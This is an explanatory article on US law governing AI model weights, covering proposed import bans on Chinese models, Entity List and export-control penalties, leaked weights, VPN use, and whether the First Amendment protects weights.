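An import ban is the strictest tool because it can apply to anyone who brings a model into the country, including someone who downloads it at home. Senator Josh Hawley proposed one for Chinese AI in January 2025, but Congress has not passed it. Customs officers can't inspect downloads the way they inspect cargo at a port, so a ban would probably have to work through download sites and cloud hosts, much like the TikTok statute, with occasional prosecutions of individuals to deter others.

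### What Congress may do next

On November 20, 2026, the House committees on Homeland Security and on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation in the passages it reviewed that any of the three had broken the law.

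The committees fear a repeat of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that models would be harder to deal with, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. But a downloaded model can run without any contact with its developer, whereas Huawei could keep servicing and updating its equipment. The committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Their case therefore depends more on hidden flaws, hacking ability and future dependence than on spying through the app.

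Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the report's 12 recommendations. The main ones are:

- build an American open-weight alternative
- set a standard for establishing where a model comes from
- create an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product
- test Chinese models systematically
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure

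The report also calls for cooperation with allies and penalties for illicit distillation. Its first recommendation is probably the most useful, because the committees found that companies choose Chinese models for their price, flexibility and performance. A good American substitute would attract those companies without a ban.

The bill of materials would fix a practical weakness in the DeepSeek order. An agency can't remove a DeepSeek-based product if it doesn't know what the product contains, and at present the supplier may not know either.

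The critical-infrastructure recommendation would be a bigger change. Private companies run many American power grids and water systems, so the rule could bind firms that have no federal contract. A great deal would depend on how "sensitive" is defined. Barring a Chinese model from controlling a power station is easy to defend, but the case is much weaker for one that drafts replies to customers about their bills.

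Two proposals in Congress would restrict more than DeepSeek's models, according to Zhou. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on October 1, would stop the federal government from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. It has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's draft defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year would make the Pentagon ban models linked to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek.

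The Senate draft also covers "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. It lists fine-tuning (further training), distillation, quantization (rounding the weights so they take up less space) and merging as ways to create one. This would prevent a supplier from selling Qwen to the Pentagon under an American name.

The Senate's wording could also cover models with both American and Chinese origins. In January 2025, DeepSeek took an open model from the American company Meta, trained it further on answers from its own R1 model, and published the result. The wording would probably cover that model because the new training data came from R1. A harder case is an American model for which a few percent of the training text came from Qwen. The developer would have to decide whether that is "substantial", and its records might not be good enough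 to determine the percentage.

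## Can someone be punished for downloading or using a restricted model?

In the United States, a private person who downloads a published open-weight model and runs it at home is almost certainly not breaking export law, even if the developer is on the Entity List. A person takes on legal risk by sending unpublished material to a listed developer, handling a file that someone else stole or exported illegally, or using a banned model for government work. Congress could change this. A Senate bill of January 2025 would have made it a crime to import Chinese AI, with up to 20 years in prison, but it has not left committee. This is general information, not legal advice.

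### What a hobbyist may do today

A hobbyist in Denver might want to try GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, a company on the Entity List. Zhipu released the model in June 2026 under the MIT licence, according to Lawfare. That licence lets people use, change and pass on the model as long as they keep the copyright notice.

She can download, keep and run the weights, because the EAR don't cover published files and the Entity List restricts only what she sends to Zhipu. She can also give a friend a copy or post one online.

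Changing the model is legal too. But if she trains GLM-5.2 further on her own data and doesn't publish the result, she has a new file in the United States that is probably subject to the EAR, even though the original model was not. She could normally send the file to a friend in Frankfurt without a licence, but not to Zhipu.

Sending material back to the developer is the riskiest thing on her list. She generally needs a licence to email Zhipu anything unpublished, such as a software fix, just as she does for her retrained model.

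A person can be punished for committing a crime with a model even if the model itself is legal to use. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Prosecutors can charge an attack like that as a computer crime regardless of which model the attacker used.

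### Fines without intent, prison for wilful violations

ECRA and IEEPA set most of the penalties, and their penalty sections are very similar.

| | ECRA | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil fine per violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Maximum criminal penalty for an individual | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
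| Mental state for a crime | Wilful | Wilful |

The civil fines in the statutes are lower than the current ones because agencies adjust the amounts for inflation. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* gives $300,000 for ECRA, and its *§ 1705. Penalties* gives $250,000 for IEEPA. The eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists the current amounts. The White House budget office (OMB) canceled the 2026 adjustment because a government shutdown had kept the statistics office from producing the price data for October 2025. Agencies therefore continue to use the 2025 amounts, as OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains. Baker McKenzie dates the cancellation to April 17.

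The maximum penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A firm that gives a listed lab a free code fix could be fined up to $374,474, or up to $2 million if it does the same work under a $1 million contract. Each violation counts separately, so five unlicensed emails could in theory bring five times that amount.

The civil penalty provisions don't mention intent, so a company can owe a fine for an honest mistake. Lawyers call this strict liability. To convict someone of a crime, the government has to show that they acted wilfully, which roughly means they knew the conduct was unlawful. If an engineer sends Zhipu an unpublished fix because nobody told her about the Entity List, her employer may face a civil fine. If the legal department had warned her and she sent it from her private email to avoid the company's checks, she could be prosecuted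 herself.

For the Entity List, General Prohibition Five in BIS's *Part 736* prohibits people from "knowingly" sending items to barred recipients. The knowledge requirement probably won't help the engineer's employer much, because the list is public and she knew whom she was writing to.

For a business, the other sanctions can be worse than the fine. Under *Part 764*, BIS can issue a denial order, which can bar a company from exporting or receiving items covered by the EAR. Agencies can also suspend a violator from government contracting. After a criminal conviction, the court can order forfeiture of property used in the violation, which could include the server.

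Most small mistakes probably don't end this way. According to BIS's enforcement guidelines, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, an investigation can end with no action, a warning letter, an administrative case or a referral to the Justice Department. A company that reports its own violation before the government learns of it can expect more lenient treatment. If a company finds a significant violation and deliberately doesn't report it, BIS counts that against the company.

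### Using something that someone else exported illegally

General Prohibition Ten extends the EAR to people who have never exported anything. It forbids buying, storing, using, lending or passing on an item "with knowledge that a violation" connected to it has occurred or is about to occur. ECRA contains a nearly identical ban. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported* states that the ban also applies to foreigners.

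Three things have to be true before this rule catches a user:

1. The item is subject to the EAR.
2. Someone has broken the export rules in connection with it, or is about to.
3. The user knows this. Under the EAR, being aware of a high probability is enough, and so is deliberately avoiding the facts.

The Denver hobbyist is safe because a published model does not meet the first test. Closed weights usually do not meet the second, because they normally need no licence for export to most countries, so there is often no violation to know about.

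An order like the one of June 2026 would change that. Mayer Brown describes the June letter as requiring Anthropic to obtain the licence, so the duty didn't fall directly on its customers. But if Anthropic had managed to keep serving US citizens that month, an American who had read about the order and lent his login to a Canadian colleague might have helped cause an unlicensed export, and helping to cause one is itself a violation. This assumes that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it, which is doubtful.

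Foreign employees could reach a controlled model without anyone sharing a login. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company's coding tool or sales platform may pass their requests to one automatically, particularly if it always switches to the newest model. The firm suggests that companies trace these connections and keep records of when they cut off access and which model they used instead.

Chip smuggling to China, which the House Select Committee on China discusses in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, raises a harder question. If an American knows that a Chinese lab trained an open-weight model on smuggled Nvidia chips, does running the model violate General Prohibition Ten? It probably does not, because the illegally exported item is the chip. The weights are a different item, and they fall outside the EAR once published.

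Someone who uses the chips themselves is in a worse position. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend AI chips without its permission could violate General Prohibition Ten, because Huawei had probably made them in breach of US controls. So a firm that runs an open Chinese model on rented Ascend chips may face more legal risk from the chips than from the model. Customers of a chatbot that runs on such chips use them only indirectly. The word "use" could perhaps cover them, but few would know which chips the chatbot runs on.

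### Leaked weights

Suppose an employee of a US developer copies the weights of a closed model and posts them on a file-sharing site. Export law may barely apply to the people who download them. It isn't clear that a thief's upload counts as publication under the EAR, but if it does, the EAR no longer apply to the file.

Trade-secret law fits the situation better. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which describes a closed model's weights well. Under the federal Economic Espionage Act, possessing a stolen trade secret can bring up to ten years in prison. The government must prove that the holder knew someone had taken it without permission, meant to use it to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that this would hurt the owner. A start-up that sells a service built on the leaked model would be easy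 to prosecute, but a student who runs it for a weekend out of curiosity would not. The maximum rises to 15 years for someone who means to benefit a foreign government.

The developer can also sue, and it has less to prove. It only needs to show that the holder acquired the file and had reason to know it came from theft or a breach of confidence. A court can order the holder to delete the file, stop using it and pay damages.

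Someone who downloads the file months later has a further defence, because information that everybody can get is no longer secret. A California appeals court took this argument seriously in a 2004 case about code for unlocking DVDs that had spread across the internet. The defence wouldn't help the original thief, and it is risky for early downloaders, because nobody can say exactly how many copies must circulate before the information stops being secret.

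Earlier leaks give some idea of how developers react. In March 2023, people shared the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which was meant only for approved researchers, and Meta asked websites to take copies down. When a customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and joked that the person who posted it might consider giving credit. Both models were weak by the standards of 2026. If a model that could find and exploit software flaws leaked, its developer and the government would have much stronger reasons to take action against people who held copies.

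### Breaking a provider's rules

Many blocks on AI services come from the company's own terms. A company may decline to serve a country because of legal risk, cost or politics, even where US law would allow it. A person there who uses a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, to reach the service is breaking a contract. The company can close the account and could in principle sue, but breaking a contract isn't a crime in itself.

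US computer-crime law used to make this distinction less clear. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access "without authorization", and prosecutors sometimes argued that breaking a website's terms was enough. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a broader reading that would have criminalized merely misusing access a person already has, but it left open some questions about which kinds of barrier count. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court held the company Power Ventures liable because it kept accessing Facebook after a written demand to stop, bypassing a technical block to do so. A user who opens a new account after a personal ban is therefore taking more of a risk than one who never read the terms.

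Lying can also turn a breach into a crime. Someone who opens accounts with stolen credit cards or another person's passport may be committing fraud. This could apply to the grey market in accounts that Chinese developers allegedly used for distillation. Prosecutors are far more likely to target someone who sells such accounts in bulk than a student in Shanghai who borrows one.

The legal position changes again if the law requires the block. US sanctions restrict what American companies may provide to people in places such as Iran and Cuba, with exceptions for some communication tools. If a provider serves someone there without permission, the provider is the obvious party to fine. But IEEPA also forbids anyone to "cause a violation", so a user who hides his location to get a prohibited service could in theory be liable too. The government has ten years to bring such a case, but it would have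 to identify the user and get him before a US court. For an ordinary user, the most likely result is a closed account.

China's rules apply more directly to users. Police can fine people up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,000) for bypassing the state-approved gateways and confiscate money they earned through the connection. In a widely reported 2023 case, police in Chengde fined a programmer 200 yuan and confiscated over a million yuan because he had used a VPN to work for a foreign company. The case didn't involve AI, but the same rule would apply to someone who used a VPN to reach Claude, though not to someone who runs a foreign open-weight model offline.

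### What Senator Hawley's bill would have banned

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced his bill on January 29, 2025, two days after DeepSeek's success had sent American technology stocks tumbling. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) contains four main prohibitions:

- importing AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China
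- exporting such technology or intellectual property to China
- AI research or development in China, or with Chinese companies, universities and laboratories
- investing in, or lending to, certain Chinese companies that work on AI

The import ban would have started 180 days after the bill became law. The bill used ECRA's penalties, so an honest mistake could have cost someone $374,474 at today's rates, and a wilful violation could have led to 20 years in prison.

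The bill doesn't define "importation", so it isn't certain that downloading a model would count. The best argument that it would is that the bill's definition of technology includes software and cloud-computing services. Cloud services are delivered over the internet, so the ban must cover at least some things that arrive that way. On this reading, using DeepSeek's app could count as importing a service, even if the user never downloads any weights.

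The counterargument is that the bill takes its definitions of "export" and two related terms from ECRA, where they clearly include electronic transfers, but gives no such definition for imports. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In 2015 a federal appeals court decided that the US International Trade Commission couldn't block digital files sent from abroad, because its statute covers imported "articles", which the court took to mean physical things. Hawley's bill doesn't use that word, so the case offers limited help to a defendant.

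A court would probably treat a direct download from a server in China as an import. The hobbyist in Denver would have a better defence if she got the model from an American website that already held a copy, because she would bring nothing into the country. The site, or whoever uploaded the file to it, would be the importer. But large sites often deliver files from several countries, and a user can't easily tell which one her copy came from. That would make it hard to prove she acted wilfully, but it wouldn't necessarily protect her from a civil fine.

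The ban covers importing, but not owning or using. A user could legally keep and run a model she downloaded before the starting date, and continue training it on her own computer. The Commerce Department would have had 90 days to write regulations, which could have settled some of these questions.

The research ban might have affected more people than the import ban. Today, the EAR doesn't cover a software fix that an American posts publicly, even if Zhipu benefits. Under the bill, an American who intentionally worked with Zhipu's engineers on that fix could be doing AI development "in collaboration with" a Chinese company, even if the result was public. The bill also forbids transferring information about AI research directly to or from China. Read literally, that could include downloading a technical report from DeepSeek's website.

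Fines for breaking the research ban would go up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company or university. Violators would also lose their federal contracts, licences and grants, and would be barred from federal financial assistance for five years. The bill doesn't set a prison term for breaking the ban, but it would add the violation to the offences that can lead to deportation under immigration law. A permanent resident who wrote a paper with a colleague at a Chinese university could therefore lose the right to live in the country.

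Senator Hawley's office gives little sign of this in its summary, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. It says that the bill would stop "American companies" from doing research with Chinese companies, but the text also covers individuals and universities. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, called the bill sweeping and warned that it could damage the American lead it was meant to protect. The bill is also roughly drafted, because its investment ban applies to a "Chinese entity of concern" but the section it cites for the definition doesn't define the term.

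The bill has not advanced. LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists one Republican sponsor, a referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day of introduction, and no amendments. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The proposals of 2026

Later proposals mostly put duties on companies and government agencies. The FIREWALL Act and the Senate's draft defence bill, for example, concern what the government buys and uses.

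In November, officials were discussing a plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb would have to do so because it runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, the aim is to discourage the use of these models without a new restriction that could anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. If it did, a company could still use Qwen but could be punished for failing to disclose it.

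Two other proposals concern dangerous models from any country. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Under either proposal, the most likely effect on users would be that a service stops working. What a shutdown order would mean for someone who already has a copy of an open-weight model is less clear.

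The Remote Access Security Act, which the House Select Committee on China wants Congress to pass, could matter more to users abroad. The bill wouldn't restrict any model by itself, but BIS could use it to require a licence for foreign access to a particular model. Someone who then faked an American location to use that model would find it much harder to argue that no export had taken place.

Americans may be more likely to become liable through sanctions on a developer than through a new import ban. PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models* describes a House bill, H.R. 8283, aimed at foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. But if the Treasury put blocking sanctions on DeepSeek, under this bill or its existing powers, an American who kept paying for its API could face a civil fine of up to $377,700 even if she didn't know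 about the sanctions. People who only run free, published weights would have better defences, some of them constitutional.

### Eight cases

The table applies these rules to eight people and firms. The last column is a judgement based on how the authorities have acted so far and how easily they could detect the conduct. "ECRA maximum" means a civil fine of $374,474 or twice the transaction's value or, for a wilful violation by an individual, a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

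| Case | Rule | Who is liable | Required knowledge | Maximum penalty | Likelihood of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hobbyist runs a listed lab's open weights | None, because the weights are public | Nobody | Not applicable | None | Close to zero |
| US firm sends that lab unpublished fixes | Entity List | The firm, and staff who take part | Little for a fine; wilfulness for a crime | ECRA maximum | Low for one email, higher for a paid project |
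| The same hobbyist downloads a new model after an import ban | Hawley's bill (not law) | Whoever imports the model | None stated for a fine; wilfulness for a crime | ECRA maximum | Low for individuals, higher for websites |
| Employer gives closed weights to a foreign engineer in the US | Usually none; deemed-export rules if BIS controls the model | The employer | None for a fine; wilfulness for a crime | ECRA maximum | Low now, high under an order like June's |
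| Person abroad gets round a location block | Provider's terms; sometimes sanctions | The user for breach of contract; the provider, and perhaps the user, under sanctions | None for breach of contract or a civil fine; wilfulness for a crime | Usually a closed account; under sanctions, $377,700 or twice the value, or 20 years and $1 million | Closed account likely, prosecution very unlikely |
| Person holds leaked closed weights | Trade-secret law | The holder | Reason to know of the theft for a lawsuit; actual knowledge and a plan to profit for a crime | Damages; usually up to 10 years in prison | Low for a curious student, high for a business |
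| Federal contractor has DeepSeek on a work laptop | DHS order and the contract | The contractor | Little for breach of contract; recklessness or worse for a false claim | Loss of contracts; triple damages plus up to $28,619 per false claim | Moderate if it is used on government work |
| Person in China uses a foreign service through a VPN | Rule on international connections | The user | None specified | 15,000 yuan and confiscated earnings | Low, though police do punish VPN users |

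The employer in the fourth case can also break the law by being too careful. US law generally forbids employers from rejecting workers because of their citizenship or national origin unless another law requires it. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. A company that keeps all its foreign engineers away from a model that BIS doesn't control would be taking a similar risk. It is safer to find out first whether access to the model requires a licence, and for whom.

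A contractor whose employee uses DeepSeek on federal work has probably broken its contract, and the employee may face discipline. The larger financial penalties come under the False Claims Act, which covers people who knowingly or recklessly make false claims for government money. If a contractor tells an agency, without checking, that it has removed DeepSeek and then sends ten invoices, it could face up to $286,190 in penalties plus triple damages.

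The low ratings for individual users partly reflect whom the US government has pursued. Commerce sent its June letter to Anthropic, and DHS addressed its DeepSeek order to federal agencies. Neither the Kaspersky ban nor the TikTok statute penalized users. Prosecutors have charged individuals in AI-related cases, but the prominent ones involve other conduct. In 2024, for example, they charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Others are accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

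An import ban would be hard to enforce against users. The House committees found that much of American businesses' use of Chinese models is hard to track, and a private copy on a home computer is even harder to find. The government would probably bring a few cases against people who had drawn attention to themselves, for instance by running a popular download site or boasting online about ignoring the ban. The risk to any one hobbyist would be small, but hobbyists couldn't reliably predict what might lead to a case against them.

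## Would a ban on publishing or downloading weights survive in court?

A narrow rule aimed at what particular weights can do, such as carry out cyberattacks, would probably survive. A ban on downloading every model from one country would be much easier to challenge, especially if a president imposed it without Congress. These are predictions, because no American court has decided whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech applies to model weights.

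The free-speech case against a ban has four steps:

1. Computer code can be speech.
2. Model weights are enough like code to count as speech too.
3. If people need a licence before they may publish speech, that is a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow.
4. Americans have a right to receive speech, even from a foreign publisher.

Most of the disagreement is about whether weights are like code, although the other steps also have limits.

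### When code counts as speech

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. US export rules required a licence, so he sued. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

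People often cite *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) for the slogan "code is speech", but the panel expressed no view on whether object code is speech, and its opinion has no legal force. Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. Some accounts say the case settled and others say the dispute had become moot, but the government did relax its encryption rules in early 2000.

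Two other appeals courts issued rulings that still stand. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption code on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It didn't strike down the export rules, but told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which upholds a rule if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

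In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, even as object code, but still upheld a ban on distributing it because the law was aimed at what the code made a computer do. This is probably the most useful older case for a government that wants to restrict weights. Even if weights are speech, a rule aimed at their hacking ability could survive for the same reason.

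The newest appeals ruling favors the government even more. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who aren't licensed gun manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (February 2026), Judge Krause held that the First Amendment covers code only when the particular use of it communicates ideas. She rejected the comparison with a musical score, because code can make something happen without expressing anything. She also noted that nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank, even though robbing one is a good way to teach someone how to do it.

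The company lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files communicated, or even which of them the law covered. The court did not decide that gun files can never be speech. *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the court denied a rehearing in April. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates, or only code with further signs of expression. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in September the Court told New Jersey to respond.

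### Weights are harder to defend than source code

A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn how a model works by reading its weights, which are a list of billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, concludes that weights are mainly instructions to a machine and that publishing them is normally not speech.

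The export rules of Bernstein's time treated code printed on paper more leniently than the same code in electronic form. Judge Marilyn Patel, who first heard his case, found that this distinction "makes little or no sense", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. She had a point, since a reader could learn the same thing from either version. A reader would learn nothing from printed weights, however, and DeepSeek-V3's would fill about 134 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page.

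Under the February ruling, courts consider what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. Most published weights would have a weak claim to protection as speech under these factors, because a company uploads them as a file and a customer loads them onto a server to run a chatbot.

Someone who publishes weights for research would have a stronger case. Suppose a university group trains a small model, writes a paper about how it stores facts, and posts the weights so that others can check the findings. Other researchers can't read the weights directly, but they can analyse them with software. Posting the weights for this purpose is close to what Bernstein wanted to do, and a ban would interfere with scientific discussion. So a court could protect this group without protecting every company that uploads a model.

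A good objection to the argument that unreadable files aren't speech is that nobody reads the bytes of a film file either, yet a ban on distributing it would clearly restrict speech, because what matters is what the file produces when a machine plays it. The usual answer is that a film file always produces the same film, which somebody made in order to say something, whereas a model produces text that nobody has written or approved in advance.

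Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, replies that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. He compares this to editorial control, which the Supreme Court recognised for social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). He also argues that people have a right to receive ideas regardless of the source. An essay in Lawfare similarly treats language models as pure speech. Restrictions would then face strict scrutiny, a test the government usually loses because it must show a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it.

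Salib takes a middle position in the *Washington University Law Review*. He argues that a chatbot's answers are neither the developer's speech nor the user's, but that the First Amendment still protects listening and tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers, though less strongly than speech itself. This position seems the most convincing. People use models to write, translate and look things up, so a ban on all of them would affect speech. A rule against releasing one model that can hack into banks would affect speech much less, since people would still have plenty of other models.

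Rozenshtein accepts part of this. He notes that the government can't ban a video game just because its object code isn't speech, and that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. In 2024 he thought this would rarely matter, because most people used models through hosted services and didn't need the weights. That reasoning is weaker for people who can't send confidential documents to an outside company, and it wouldn't apply if the government also banned the hosted version.

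### A licence before publication

Courts are much more suspicious of a rule that stops publication in advance than of one that punishes people afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security.

Courts may give less protection to technical information about weapons. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

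Licensing schemes for speech are sometimes legal if they have the right safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court to defend any refusal. The judge also had to rule quickly. The panel in Bernstein's case applied these requirements to the export rules. *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, a report by the press-freedom group RCFP, recounts Fletcher's objection that officials could hold up speech indefinitely without clear criteria.

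A later case about permits for events in a Chicago park relaxed the requirements for rules that don't depend on what people say. The authority doesn't have to start the lawsuit, but it still needs clear standards, and applicants must be able to challenge a refusal in court. A rule based on a model's measured hacking ability might qualify for these looser requirements.

ECRA would be an awkward basis for either kind of scheme because it removes most ordinary court review of licensing decisions. That is harsh on applicants in any case, and if weights are speech, it could make the whole scheme unconstitutional. A private letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would raise further problems if Commerce used one to block publication, because it need not include criteria or a deadline.

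In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections either way. Under a scheme modelled on the film and park cases, the government might have 30 days to test a model, and could refuse a licence only if the model exceeded a published threshold for dangerous abilities. It would have to defend a refusal before a judge within a few weeks, and could show any secret test results to the judge alone.

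Rozenshtein's analysis implies that the Constitution doesn't usually require such safeguards for weights, and Barthold's implies that they might not be enough. The EFF, a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that controls on AI models raise the same speech concerns as the old controls on encryption, especially when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. Vagle's general approach still looks best for a government that wants its rule to last, because the safeguards would slow officials only a little, and without them a single court ruling could end the whole scheme.

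Courts may also treat a temporary block on weights more leniently than one on a newspaper article, because publication is irreversible. In 2016 an appeals court refused to let Defense Distributed post its gun files while an earlier lawsuit against the State Department continued. Without deciding whether the files were speech, the majority reasoned that the company would only be delayed if it later won, but files already posted would stay online if it lost. A judge asked to allow the release of a dangerous model would probably find that reasoning attractive.

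### Receiving a model from abroad

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a law that made the post office hold back mail it judged to be foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont, an American publisher of pamphlets, sued after the post office held back a copy of the *Peking Review*. The Court ruled for him because the government could not make people ask for what they wanted to read, even if they only had to return a card.

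This case matters for Chinese models because a foreign organisation abroad has no First Amendment rights of its own, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, therefore can't challenge a US ban as a violation of its freedom of speech, but an American who wants to download its model can make a claim similar to Lamont's.

*Lamont* clearly protects papers and articles. Senator Hawley's 2025 bill could be read to forbid downloading a technical report from DeepSeek's website, and a court would almost certainly refuse to enforce that part. Whether *Lamont* protects a weights file depends on the same dispute about what weights are.

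In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. It accepted the government's concern that China could collect sensitive data on 170 million American users, gave weight to Congress's judgement on national security, and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

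A similar law against DeepSeek's app would therefore have a good chance of surviving in court, since Congress could make the same finding about data. That finding wouldn't justify a ban on weights, because a downloaded copy doesn't have to send data to anyone.

So a ban on downloads would need another justification, such as the risk that models contain hidden flaws or help with cyberattacks. The government could reasonably make these arguments for banning a particular model that failed its tests. The arguments are weaker for banning all Chinese models, including small ones that only translate text or sort photographs, while equally capable American models remain legal.

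### IEEPA's exemption for informational materials

A president who wanted to act without Congress would probably turn to IEEPA, the sanctions statute. But the Berman amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and strengthened in 1994, bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict, directly or indirectly, imports or exports of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute's examples include films, photographs, compact discs and news feeds.

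The amendment helped TikTok in 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA to order bans on TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The government argued that it was only regulating business deals between companies. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington disagreed, finding that the purpose and effect of the TikTok order were to stop Americans from sharing videos and photographs through the app. He blocked the ban on new downloads in September and the remaining restrictions in December. A Pennsylvania judge reached a similar conclusion in October in a case brought by three people who made TikTok videos.

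The WeChat case, which people often mention alongside these rulings, rested on different grounds. Judge Laurel Beeler in California blocked the order against WeChat because it raised serious First Amendment questions. Many Chinese Americans relied on the app to talk to family and friends and had no real substitute. This reasoning would help an American DeepSeek user much less, because many other chatbots are available.

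The amendment could plausibly cover weights. They are information in the ordinary sense of the word, the statute's list of examples is open-ended, and the format doesn't matter. But everything on the list is something people read, watch or listen to, while weights work more like software. The Treasury's Iran sanctions rules, for example, don't extend the exemption to exports of software subject to the EAR. Published weights normally aren't subject to the EAR, though, so this restriction wouldn't usually exclude them. Since 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

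A challenge to an IEEPA order banning free downloads looks slightly more likely to succeed than to fail. A challenge to a ban on paying for DeepSeek's API would be weaker, because the customer is buying a continuing service. However, a lawyer could argue that this ban indirectly blocks the chatbot's answers, which are text.

The amendment doesn't limit ECRA in the same way, because it restricts the president's powers under IEEPA, a separate statute. Congress also exempted certain national-security export controls from the amendment. The difference mattered less from 2001 to 2018, when the previous export statute had lapsed and presidents kept the EAR in force through IEEPA. ECRA then gave the EAR a new basis.

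One important exception is Section 4817, the emerging-technology power that Commerce cited in June, which forbids controls on materials that IEEPA exempts. For the rest of the EAR, the published exclusion has a similar effect to the Berman amendment, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. But the exclusion is less secure, because BIS can change its own regulation, while only Congress can change the amendment.

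### Suing over an export control

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can cancel a federal agency's decision if the agency ignored important evidence, gave no good reasons or skipped a required public comment period. Judge Nichols relied partly on this law in December 2020, finding that Commerce had probably failed to consider obvious alternatives to a TikTok ban.

ECRA exempts most export-control decisions from this kind of review, so a developer can't win just by showing that BIS tested its model badly or that a weaker control would have worked. The developer can still bring two other kinds of claim.

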